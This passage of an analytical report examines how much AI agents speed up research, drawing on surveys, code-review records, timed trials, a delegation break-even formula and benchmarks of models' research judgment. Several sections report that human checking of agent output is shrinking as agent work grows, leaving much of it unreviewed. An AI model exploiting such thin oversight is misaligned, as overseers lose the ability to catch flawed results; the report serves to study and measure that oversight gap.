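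OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the participants, all of whom had signed up to use AI. When asked what made the tools hard to use, 45.4 percent named the time they spent checking and correcting output, more than named any other problem. Respondents also estimated that coding of the same quality would take 2.83 times as long without AI. Both answers can be true, since a scientist who needs 10 hours to write a program by hand would need about 3.5 hours with AI at that rate, and could spend 2 of those checking. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse.

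Google's figures may also overstate the time AI saves. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 25 percent reported a shrinking one. The paper also reports that scientists spend substantial time verifying AI output, which Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) says offsets some of the gains. If the seven hours don't account for this checking, the real saving is smaller.

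The backlog is weaker evidence about safety research than it looks, because Codreanu and colleagues attribute it partly to physical experiments, which AI doesn't speed up much. A chemist with fifty new hypotheses still has to make the compounds, but a safety researcher with fifty new ideas for reducing sycophancy can have agents test them all if she has enough computing power. She then has a backlog of results to check. This fits the survey's finding that work moves to whichever stage AI has helped least, which is running the tests for the chemist and checking them for the safety researcher.

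### Review records from one software company

Software companies keep better records, because programmers usually submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before the code merges. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged, and they reached that target ten months later.

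The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that people commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and people approved roughly half without comment throughout.

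Those percentages understate the change because the total was growing. The table applies them to a company that goes from 100 pull requests and 10 reviewers to 310 pull requests and 15 reviewers.

| What people did with the pull request | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Didn't review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

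Each reviewer commented on about four pull requests at both dates. He and colleagues had no record of how long anyone spent reading, so suppose a review with comments takes 30 minutes and a silent approval takes 5. Review time per person would then have risen about a quarter, from 142 to 179 minutes, while the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. In this case people coped with the extra work mainly by checking less of it, as the senior researcher with ten results a week might do.

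He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging, compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. That time includes waiting, such as when a pull request sits overnight for a reply, so reviewers did not necessarily work 20 percent longer. AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

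Delays lasted longest for pull requests that people reviewed carefully. Among those that drew a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours from first commit to merging before the mandate, and about 73 hours or more in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered only because the company sent a smaller share of its code through this kind of review.

Lighter review did no visible damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human reviewers may have been catching little that mattered, AI reviewers may have caught the problems instead, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, because these measures miss outages, slow decay of the code and faults that nobody has noticed. Errors in safety experiments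 are even harder to notice, since a biased grader breaks nothing that would prompt anyone to withdraw the study.

The study covers one company, which gave its developers AI tools with no spending limit and built many of its products recently. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than about the size of the increase. They treat the comparisons between AI-written and other code as correlations.

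### Other software data

In public code projects, by contrast, agents' work was less likely to be reviewed at all. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found this for pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub, although the gap with human pull requests was closing. The median agent pull request also merged faster than the median human one in every month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from all five agents it covers merged faster than human ones, but those from four of the five drew more comments.

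Task choice probably explains part of the conflict with He and colleagues. Developers may give agents small, well-defined jobs that need little review no matter who does them. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author, which removes some of that difference. The public studies also identify agents by their accounts, so they count code as human if a person wrote it with heavy AI help and submitted it under their own name.

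*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a third data set, which covers 278,790 review conversations. People went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. If every round took the same time, that would add 7 minutes to an hour of review, far less than the threefold increase, from 5 hours to 15, that would halve the gain in the sycophancy study. However, the data only cover pull requests that got a review conversation, and many agent pull requests never get one.

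Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, developers did about 2.2 times as much coding per release as before (2.8 divided by 1.3). Downloads didn't rise to match the coding either. Review may explain the gap, but developers may also have written code that nobody needed, or waited for product managers to decide what to ship.

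### What happens when researchers time people

Very few studies have timed people while they check AI work. One is METR's randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterward that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

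METR also labeled recordings of the developers' screens. When AI was available, the developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted less than 44 percent of the code it generated, so some of that time went into reading code they threw away.

The trial is dated, because it used models from early 2025 and developers used them as assistants inside a code editor, reading suggestions as they arrived. Checking is a different task when a researcher returns to find that an agent has written a training script, run it six times and drafted the findings. The 9 percent of time spent checking in the trial is useful mainly for showing that checking can take a small share of a person's time even when AI slows the work down overall.

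*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports the results of METR's follow-up trial in late 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were now about 18 percent faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. New recruits were about 4 percent faster. METR thinks both figures probably understate the gain, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the tasks where AI helps most were the most likely to be left out. A trial in a safety team would have the same problem, since few researchers would now agree to write every other experiment by hand.

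### Why surveys can't fill the gap

Most of the evidence comes from surveys, because asking people is much easier than timing them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how AI changed the value of their work, the median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

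METR distinguishes the two because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard for her data in half an hour. It would have taken her two days by hand, so she reports an enormous speedup, but she would never have built it by hand because it wasn't worth two days to her project. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys answer this way, which would inflate results like the median fourfold gain that 130 research staff reported in March. That poll asked about output, so it gives no figure for time spent checking AI work.

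How much checking a survey implies depends heavily on how its questions are worded. In the sycophancy study, if execution becomes ten times faster, the researcher works 2.9 times as fast with 5 hours of checking and 1.7 times as fast with 15. In METR's survey, the same people gave answers about speed that match 5 hours of checking and answers about value that match 15.

The sample is also a problem, because METR found respondents through GitHub, university directories, the social network X and its staff's contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. METR also reviewed the answers of seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that the developers in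 the 2025 trial had misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

In the survey, METR asked people how they divided their working time between activities and how they reviewed what agents did. Those answers could directly address the question, but METR didn't have the capacity to analyze them. They are self-reports, though people may find it easier to say how they spent last week than to imagine last week without AI.

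### Inside the AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. OpenAI also used a classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at researchers' tasks and how often people had to step in. It estimated that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

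OpenAI doesn't report how long interventions take, and one could be a ten-second correction or an hour spent finding out why a result looked wrong. The amount of agent work still limits how carefully people can check it. At 3.1 agent-workdays, each researcher is responsible for about 25 hours of agent work a day. Checking that work would take just over four hours a day at 10 minutes per agent hour, and more than eight at 20 minutes. Anthropic's agents worked six hours for every employee hour in August, or 48 hours in an eight-hour day, so checking their work at 10 minutes per agent hour would take the entire day.

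People at both companies clearly do other things, so either they check an hour of agent work in much less than 10 minutes, or they leave most of it unchecked. Leaving work unchecked isn't necessarily careless. Some agents work under other agents, and their work reaches a person only as part of a larger result. Others try ideas that fail, and a person may not need to read the details.

Agents have also saved people some time. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at the office hours its teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. The engineers who ran those sessions could spend some of the saved time on review, but OpenAI doesn't say how they have used it.

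None of these figures describes a safety team. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and Anthropic's ratio covers employees in general. Published accounts of safety work don't provide such figures either. Chen and colleagues, for example, checked the shared tests in their August study by hand but don't report how long it took. At a minute per item, checking the roughly 2,000 to 3,000 items would have taken 33 to 50 hours, or less than two minutes for each method the agents proposed. Without figures for how many hours senior safety researchers spend reviewing agents' work, the claim that checking already takes up most of their time rests on impressions.

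Elsewhere, checking was the most common complaint among the scientists OpenAI surveyed, and at the company He and colleagues studied, human reviewers couldn't keep up with the code. Neither finding establishes that people spend more hours checking than they did before agents. In the one case with good records, the clearest change was in how much work went through without careful review.

### A time record for a safety team

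A safety team could measure how much of its time goes into checking AI work with a few months of record-keeping. The simplest method is to prompt people at random times. Suppose software asks ten researchers four times a day whether they are currently scoping, executing, checking an agent's work, checking a person's work, deciding what to do next, or doing something else. Over 60 working days that gives 2,400 answers. If 30 percent of them are "checking an agent's work", the team's true share over that period is probably within about two percentage points of 30. The uncertainty would be larger for safety researchers in general, because ten colleagues may all work in a similar way. Random prompts avoid the main fault of surveys, which ask people to reconstruct a week or imagine a world without AI.

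The team would also have to log every result agents produced, including those nobody opened, and record how long a person spent on each and whether she read the summary, read the code, inspected the raw answers or reran the experiment. Without this second log, checking would seem to have become easier when the team was only doing less of it. In the sycophancy study, a fall from 15 hours to 3 could mean that the agent now presents its grader's odd cases in a form that takes minutes to read, or that the researcher has stopped reading them.

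A second person could tell these apart by fully rechecking a random sample of results, without knowing how much attention each had received. If the hours per result fell and the second person found no more errors than before, checking would have become more efficient and the bottleneck would be easing. If the hours fell and the errors rose, the team would be moving faster by accepting more results on trust. If the hours per result stayed the same while unopened results accumulated, the team would have the queue that the bottleneck argument predicts.

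The record should start before the team hands more of its work to agents, because nobody can reconstruct the baseline afterward. Many teams can no longer measure how they worked without agents, but they could still compare experiments that use a shared, well-tested grader with experiments that need a new one, or compare the months before and after a new model arrives. A laboratory could publish the hours and counts without revealing what the experiments were about.

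## Whether checking an experiment is faster than redoing it

An agent that runs a study saves a researcher time only if instructing it, checking its result and fixing its mistakes take less time than doing the study herself. Checking time is the hardest of these to estimate, because checking can mean anything from reading a summary for ten minutes to building a second experiment from scratch.

### Five depths of checking

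A reviewer can read the report, read the code, rerun the code, rewrite it from the description, or repeat the study on new data. The table gives illustrative hours for the sycophancy study, in which execution takes 29 hours by hand.

| Depth | Her hours | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | 1 | A missing control group, a conclusion that goes beyond the numbers, a poor measure | Anything the report leaves out |
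| Reading the code and some raw answers | 5 | Test questions that also appear in the training data, a grader that counts polite disagreement as agreement | Faults in the run itself, such as a half-trained model |
| Rerunning the code | 2 | Missing files, numbers that nobody can obtain again, a gap that came from lucky seeds | Every bug in the code, because the rerun repeats it |
| Rewriting it from the description | 29 or more | Bugs and unstated choices in the original | Flaws in the design, which both versions share |
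| Repeating the study on new data | 10 | A result that holds only for the original 500 questions | A poor measure, if the new questions are trivia too |

Rerunning an experiment takes little of a researcher's time if the agent left its code in order, because most of the work is automated. The *American Journal of Political Science* reruns the analyses in its papers, which took an average of eight person-hours per manuscript, including preparing the files for public release, according to Inside Higher Ed. Agents can do part of this work. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow applied to 384 political science studies.

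Rewriting an experiment to check it can take longer than the original work. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) identifies the usual obstacles as missing-value treatment, sample restrictions and variable transformations, which papers often leave unstated. If a reviewer rewrites a sycophancy study and gets 30 percent where the agent reported 22, she doesn't yet know whether she or the agent made a mistake or the description left something out. She has to find the cause of the difference before she can judge the result.

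Rerunning an experiment can confirm its numbers without showing that its conclusions follow from them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and had authors of those papers grade the results. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result they reported, so a rerun should have confirmed their numbers, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. One agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The grader found that error by reading the paper, and rerunning the code would not have exposed it.

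Many researchers don't read the code that AI writes for them. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* analyzes 527 accounts of AI-assisted programming, in which about half the scientists mentioned running the code and about a fifth mentioned reading it. Only 3 percent mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent mentioned a review by somebody else. Their confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the method they used. Professional developers may be more careful. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 75 percent of the developers in METR's trial said they read every line that AI wrote. But METR asked about habits, while the scientists described one occasion in their own words and may have left steps out.

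### Why some results take minutes to check

Mathematical proofs written for a proof checker, such as Lean, are the easiest results to check. The program checks every step, so nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is valid. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that somebody still has to make sure the formal statement matches the paper's claim. That can take an hour or a week, but it is usually much less work than finding the proof.

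The checking program can also be wrong. In the same project, agents built a system to certify lower limits on the best possible answers to 289 optimization problems, and reported success on 269. Agents later audited the system and found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs and a fresh run, the number of successes fell to 203.

A score on a held-out test takes almost as little work to check, because whoever wrote the test has already done the judging, but anything the writer didn't think of goes unchecked. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes, grades them with automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three of the software projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and would have rejected many that had passed. The maintainers also accepted only 68 percent of 47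 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, so their verdicts are a noisy standard. However, their verdicts cover readability and damage to other code, which the tests may not.

An analysis with many unstated choices is slow to check because the reviewer has to find each choice before she can judge it. In the sycophancy study, these include how to treat a refusal and how to label an answer that agrees and then disagrees. If there are 30 such choices and the agent gets each one right 98 percent of the time, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. That leaves about a 45 percent chance that at least one is wrong, and the reviewer can't tell from the final chart which of the 30 to look at.

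### What a researcher learns by writing the code

Researchers rarely have a finished specification to give an agent when the coding starts. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* draws on earlier studies of scientific programming, which found that scientists discover what their software has to do as it develops alongside the science.

The sycophancy researcher might plan to count how often the model "switches to the user's wrong answer". While writing the grader, she reads fifty answers and finds two that her plan doesn't cover, one that gives both the right answer and the user's and one that declines to answer. To decide how to handle them, she has to work out what she means by sycophancy, and she may conclude that the measure needs changing. An agent given the same plan would pick a rule for each case and carry on, and she might never learn that her plan was incomplete.

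If this is right, researchers spend some of the time that delegation appears to save on writing longer instructions or doing more checking. An agent can reduce this loss by listing the choices it made, since reading a list is quicker than finding each problem in turn, but the list will include only what the agent recognized as a choice.

The argument doesn't apply equally to all code. Adapting a training script to a new machine teaches her nothing about sycophancy. Most of what she learns from the 16 hours of coding probably comes from the few hours she spends writing the grader and the test questions, so she could write those herself and delegate the rest.

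### What researchers have timed

The most direct comparison of checking with doing is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare AI work with human work without being told which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes, or 27 percent as long, to review a finished piece of work. The experts estimated the time to do each task, and colleagues checked their estimates, while software recorded the review time.

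Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated how long a task would take if an expert reviewed the AI's attempt and redid the task whenever the attempt was worse than human work. Ignoring the few minutes the model needs, this saves time only if the model does better than the human more than 27 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so 12.5 percent of the time, so it would have slowed experts down. GPT-5 did so 39 percent of the time and would have made them 1.12 times as fast. Even with a perfect model, experts would still spend 109 minutes on review, which limits the speedup to 404/109, or 3.7 times.

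Assuming that every losing attempt must be completely redone is harsh, since the experts judged most of GPT-5's losing attempts usable or better. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recalculated the speedup for GPT-5 without assuming how long a repair takes and got a range from 1.12 to 3.56 times. He also points out that nobody measured how many faults the reviewers missed. Tracing every number to its source is a different job from ranking two reports by quality, and it could take much longer than 109 minutes.

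METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimated how long people would need to fix an AI agent's code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks, and none of the 15 submissions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to use. The four that had passed the automatic tests needed about 26 more minutes of human work each, while the people who originally did the tasks took an average of 1.3 hours. The model is long out of date and METR calls the estimates very rough, but they suggest that fixing code with a working core takes about a third as long as writing it.

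Researchers have mostly set a time limit for checking research without timing the original work. In Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), each of 103 teams of about three researchers had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and try out robustness checks. That is at most about 21 person-hours per team, surely far less than the papers took to produce. Teams working without AI reproduced the results 94 percent of the time. Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT took longer and reproduced them 37 percent of the time, but the trial took place in 2024, before today's agents.

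There is even less data on research that agents run from start to finish. Kirgis and colleagues write that grading the agents' papers took experts days, but they don't give hours. The authors who graded them had spent months on the same questions, so checking was much faster than doing the work, but only for people who had already done it. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume three working days to check each of the 53 papers and proposals that their agents produced in a few weeks, which comes to about 160 days. They think three days is probably too low. They say that a typical researcher in their fields publishes a few papers a year. At four a year, a paper takes about 60 working days, so three days of checking would be 5 percent of that time.

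No published study appears to have compared how long people take to check a safety experiment with how long they take to redo it. The figures from other fields, from 5 percent to about a third, come from different kinds of checking on different kinds of work. They mostly leave out what happens when a checker approves something false.

### A break-even rule

Whether to delegate depends on the cost of mistakes as well as on hours. A simple rule puts both in the same unit:

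doing it herself = H + eL

delegating = S + C + (1 − p)dR + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

- H is the time she would need to carry out the experiment herself.
- e is the chance that her own result is wrong.
- L is the number of hours she or others lose by acting on a wrong result.
- S is the time she spends specifying the work for the agent.
- C is the time she spends checking what comes back.
- p is the chance that the agent's result is sound.
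- d is the chance that her check catches a flaw, if there is one.
- R is the time it takes to repair a flaw she has caught.

(S and R here are unrelated to the letters in the sycophancy rate.) When she delegates, she always incurs S + C. With probability (1 − p)d the result is flawed and she notices, which adds R. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it is flawed and she doesn't notice, which adds L. The rule leaves out false alarms, in which she rejects a sound result and wastes time looking for a fault. Including them would make delegating look somewhat less worthwhile.

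Illustrative values for the sycophancy study are H = 29, e = 0.1, S = 2, C = 5, p = 0.5, d = 0.4 and R = 10. Only R and e have some support. METR's estimate that a repair takes a third of the original time would make R about 10. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a large project in economics and political science that found coding errors, excluding minor ones, in 25 percent of the papers it reproduced. Not every coding error makes a conclusion wrong, so 10 percent is plausible for e.

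If the researcher does the experiment herself, the expected total is 29 + 0.1L hours, where L is the number of hours a wrong result would waste. If she delegates it, the expected total is 2 + 5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.6 × L, or 9 + 0.3L hours. Delegating therefore takes less time when L is below 100, and doing it herself takes less when L is above 100. If a wrong result would waste 20 hours, say on a follow-up experiment, the total is 15 hours for delegating and 31 for doing it herself. If it would send a colleague down a false path for 500 hours, the total is 159 hours for delegating and 79 for doing it herself.

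The comparison is slightly biased toward doing it herself, because H doesn't include the time she would spend checking her own work. Adding five hours for that moves the break-even point to L = 125.

Lijo applied the same idea to measured data from an experiment in which consultants worked with or without GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

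### Changing the odds

The next table gives the break-even value of L for other values of p and d, with everything else unchanged. She should delegate when the loss from a wrong result would be smaller than the value shown.

| Chance the agent's result is sound (p) | d = 0.2 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38 | 49 | 78 | 260 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 100 | 190 | always delegate |
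| 0.7 | 153 | 260 | 1,010 | always delegate |
| 0.9 | always delegate | always delegate | always delegate | always delegate |

In the bottom row, the agent is as reliable as she is, so any check makes its work safer than hers, and delegating also takes her less time. In the other rows, the break-even point rises steeply as the undetected error rate, (1 − p)(1 − d), approaches e. When L is very large, the hours hardly matter, and delegating makes sense only if (1 − p)(1 − d) is no higher than e.

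She can also raise p by doing part of the work herself. Suppose writing the grader takes her four more hours and raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, because she settles the ambiguous cases. The break-even point then moves from 100 hours to 210.

She doesn't know p, though, and estimating it takes a long time. Lijo gives the standard calculation, in which she needs about 3/q consecutive results that pass a careful audit to be 95 percent confident that an agent's error rate is below q. For an error rate of 10 percent, that means 29 results, or 435 hours at 15 hours each. She can't use the five-hour check instead, because it misses more than half the flaws. The developer may have replaced the model by the time she finishes.

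If she overestimates p, she will probably check too little. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers checking financial briefs containing nine figures. Reviewers told that 3 percent of the briefs contained an error, when 30 percent did, looked up seven fewer figures on average than those told the true rate. They missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, while the correctly informed reviewers missed none. People may behave differently, but a researcher who has just had ten good results from an agent has a similar reason to skip the check.

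C is also a choice. In the earlier example, a reviewer facing 100 faulty results caught 40 by spending five hours on each and 76 by spending 15. Suppose rewriting the whole study in 29 hours would catch 90, because comparing two separately written versions can expose faults that look right to a reader. The last table gives the total hours for each approach.

| Approach | L = 20 | L = 100 | L = 500 |
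|---|---|---|---|
| Do it herself, with no agent | 31 | 39 | 79 |
| Delegate and check for 5 hours | 15 | 39 | 159 |
| Delegate and check for 15 hours | 23 | 33 | 81 |
| Delegate and rewrite it all as a check | 37 | 41 | 61 |

Working alone is never the researcher's best option here. For a pilot study, a quick check of the agent's work is enough. If a wrong result would lose her 100 hours, 15 hours of checking is worthwhile. If it would lose her 500 hours, she does best to have the agent run the study, redo all of it herself, and compare the results. This takes longer than working alone and saves her no execution time, so at high stakes the agent's benefit is a second result to compare with her own.

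## How well models choose and scope experiments

The break-even rule applies once the researcher has a design to hand over. In the sycophancy study she spends six hours producing that design, and agents would save her more time if they could also choose the question and plan the experiment. Four groups tested parts of this work in 2026. The best model beat human experts in one test but did only slightly better than chance in another, largely because the tests called for different decisions.

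| Test | What the model had to decide | How the testers judged it |
|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Which of two safety proposals is better | Agreement with experienced safety researchers |
| TasteVal | Which experiment to run next on a problem that people had set | Score on a held-out test and the computing power used to reach it |
| Shadow evaluations | How to answer an open research question | Reviews by people who had spent months on the same question |
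| InnovationEval | What new training method to develop | Gain over existing methods, compared with the gain from a recent human invention |

### Choosing between two safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research. Baig was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and Joren and Benton work at Anthropic. They took 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the program, had Claude Opus 4.6 infer what question might have prompted each one, and ended up with 45 questions. One was what research would help when a model's defenses against prompt injection score well on benchmarks but new attacks still get through in real use. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a series of mostly automatic filters cut these to three.

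Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four of them scoring each proposal. A 1 meant a typical language-model idea, a 3 meant something a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 meant the work of an experienced full-time alignment researcher.

These ratings, which Baig and colleagues collected for another purpose, are evidence about how well a model can scope a study. Of 1,071 ratings, 51 percent were 3 or higher, 14 percent were 4 or higher and 2 percent were 5. With heavy filtering, a model that is now several generations old reached the level of a junior researcher about half the time and almost never reached the level of a senior one. The filters favored proposals that resembled the human-written ones, so the method might do worse in a new area where no good proposals exist yet.

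The researchers often disagreed about which proposals were better. When they rated proposals alone, two people who scored the same pair preferred the same one 53 percent of the time, about the 50 percent expected by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore added a discussion stage, in which pairs of researchers spent an hour discussing their differences on every five questions and then revised their scores. In the transcripts, 17 percent of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and 9 percent because somebody didn't know of earlier work. Discussion can resolve both kinds, but another 23 percent came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21 percent from different views on how much weight to give importance, novelty and tractability.

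Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 53 percent across all ratings before discussion and 49 percent after. Among ratings that researchers had marked as "strong" confidence, agreement was 59 percent before discussion and 68 percent after, but keeping only those ratings discarded more than four fifths of the comparisons. The "strong" ratings probably became more reliable after discussion because people whose confidence rested on a misreading found out when they talked.

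The final benchmark keeps only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. To stop a few proposals from dominating, Baig and colleagues allowed each to appear at most ten times. That left 92 pairs, with the researcher's preference in each treated as the correct answer.

### What 77 percent agreement means

Other researchers agreed with those answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team took one score for each proposal, from someone who hadn't discussed that proposal with the researcher who set the answer, and checked which was higher. The estimate covers 85 of the 92 pairs because the other seven were ties. It could have been from 70 to 82 percent, depending on which pairs the team dropped to enforce the limit of ten. A more common method, using only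 people who scored both proposals, gives 83 percent but covers just 50 pairs. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so a model's score depends partly on how closely its choices match that person's taste.

Some arithmetic helps to interpret the figure. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each researcher finds it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

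a² + (1 − a)²

For the agreement rate to equal 77 percent, *a*, the probability that a judgment is correct, has to be about 0.87. A model that always found the better proposal would then score only 87 percent on the benchmark, because 13 percent of the benchmark's answers would be wrong. The 53 percent agreement among researchers working alone implies an *a* of about 0.62, so an experienced researcher choosing between two of these proposals would be right only a little more often than chance.

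Even these figures may be too generous. If the researchers share a mistaken belief, they will agree and still be wrong, as Bowkis and colleagues warn. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it is unknown which would have led to useful results.

Agreement of this kind isn't unusual in research. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Because NeurIPS rejects most submissions, two committees picking papers at random would have agreed more than half the time.

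Human judgment is therefore a reasonable standard for separating good proposals from weak ones, and a gap of two points on a five-point scale requires no more than that. But it is a poor standard for choosing among several good proposals. The sycophancy researcher would probably face this harder choice when deciding whether to base her study on trivia questions, essay feedback or business plans.

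### How the models did

The models scored between 41 and 60 percent on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model to beat chance by more than the margin of error, which is about ten points either way for each model. It scored 48 percent when set to think briefly and 60 percent when set to think at length. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

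Part of the shortfall came from the models giving a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The rubric, which both the researchers and the models saw, said to ignore this because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If it got 60 percent of all 92 pairs right, it must have got only about four of the remaining 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. Both proposals in each of those 18 pairs came from the same question, and hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on them by 17 points.

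The test may have been harder for models than for people for two reasons. The researchers who set the answers had discussed the proposals, while each model judged alone. Opus 4.6 had also removed the proposals it rated poorly, so the remaining differences may be ones that models have trouble detecting. Neither reason explains why some models changed their judgments when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order, which shifted their stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

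### Deciding which experiment to run next

Models did much better on a different kind of decision in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). The paper divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two. Each of its eight tasks is a problem with a numerical score. In an example task that Jaffe and Sherburn wrote but didn't use, the goal is to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts new text as well as possible.

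Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two roles to separate judgment from programming skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, described experiments in words and read the results. The Coder, which was always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The Researcher could use one high-end GPU for 40 hours, running one experiment at a time.

The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then worked through the same Coder with the same 40 hours of GPU time and no AI help with design or interpretation. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was used as the baseline.

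The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

The multiplier is the number of hours an expert needed to reach a score divided by the number the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers on individual tasks often differed by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

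The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. These rates can differ because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a small improvement in score can save a lot of time. Suppose an expert scores 0.90 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that scores 11 percent higher at every point reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, which gives it a multiplier of 2. The three-month doubling therefore describes how soon models reach an expert's result more than how far they go beyond it.

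The transcripts show that models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

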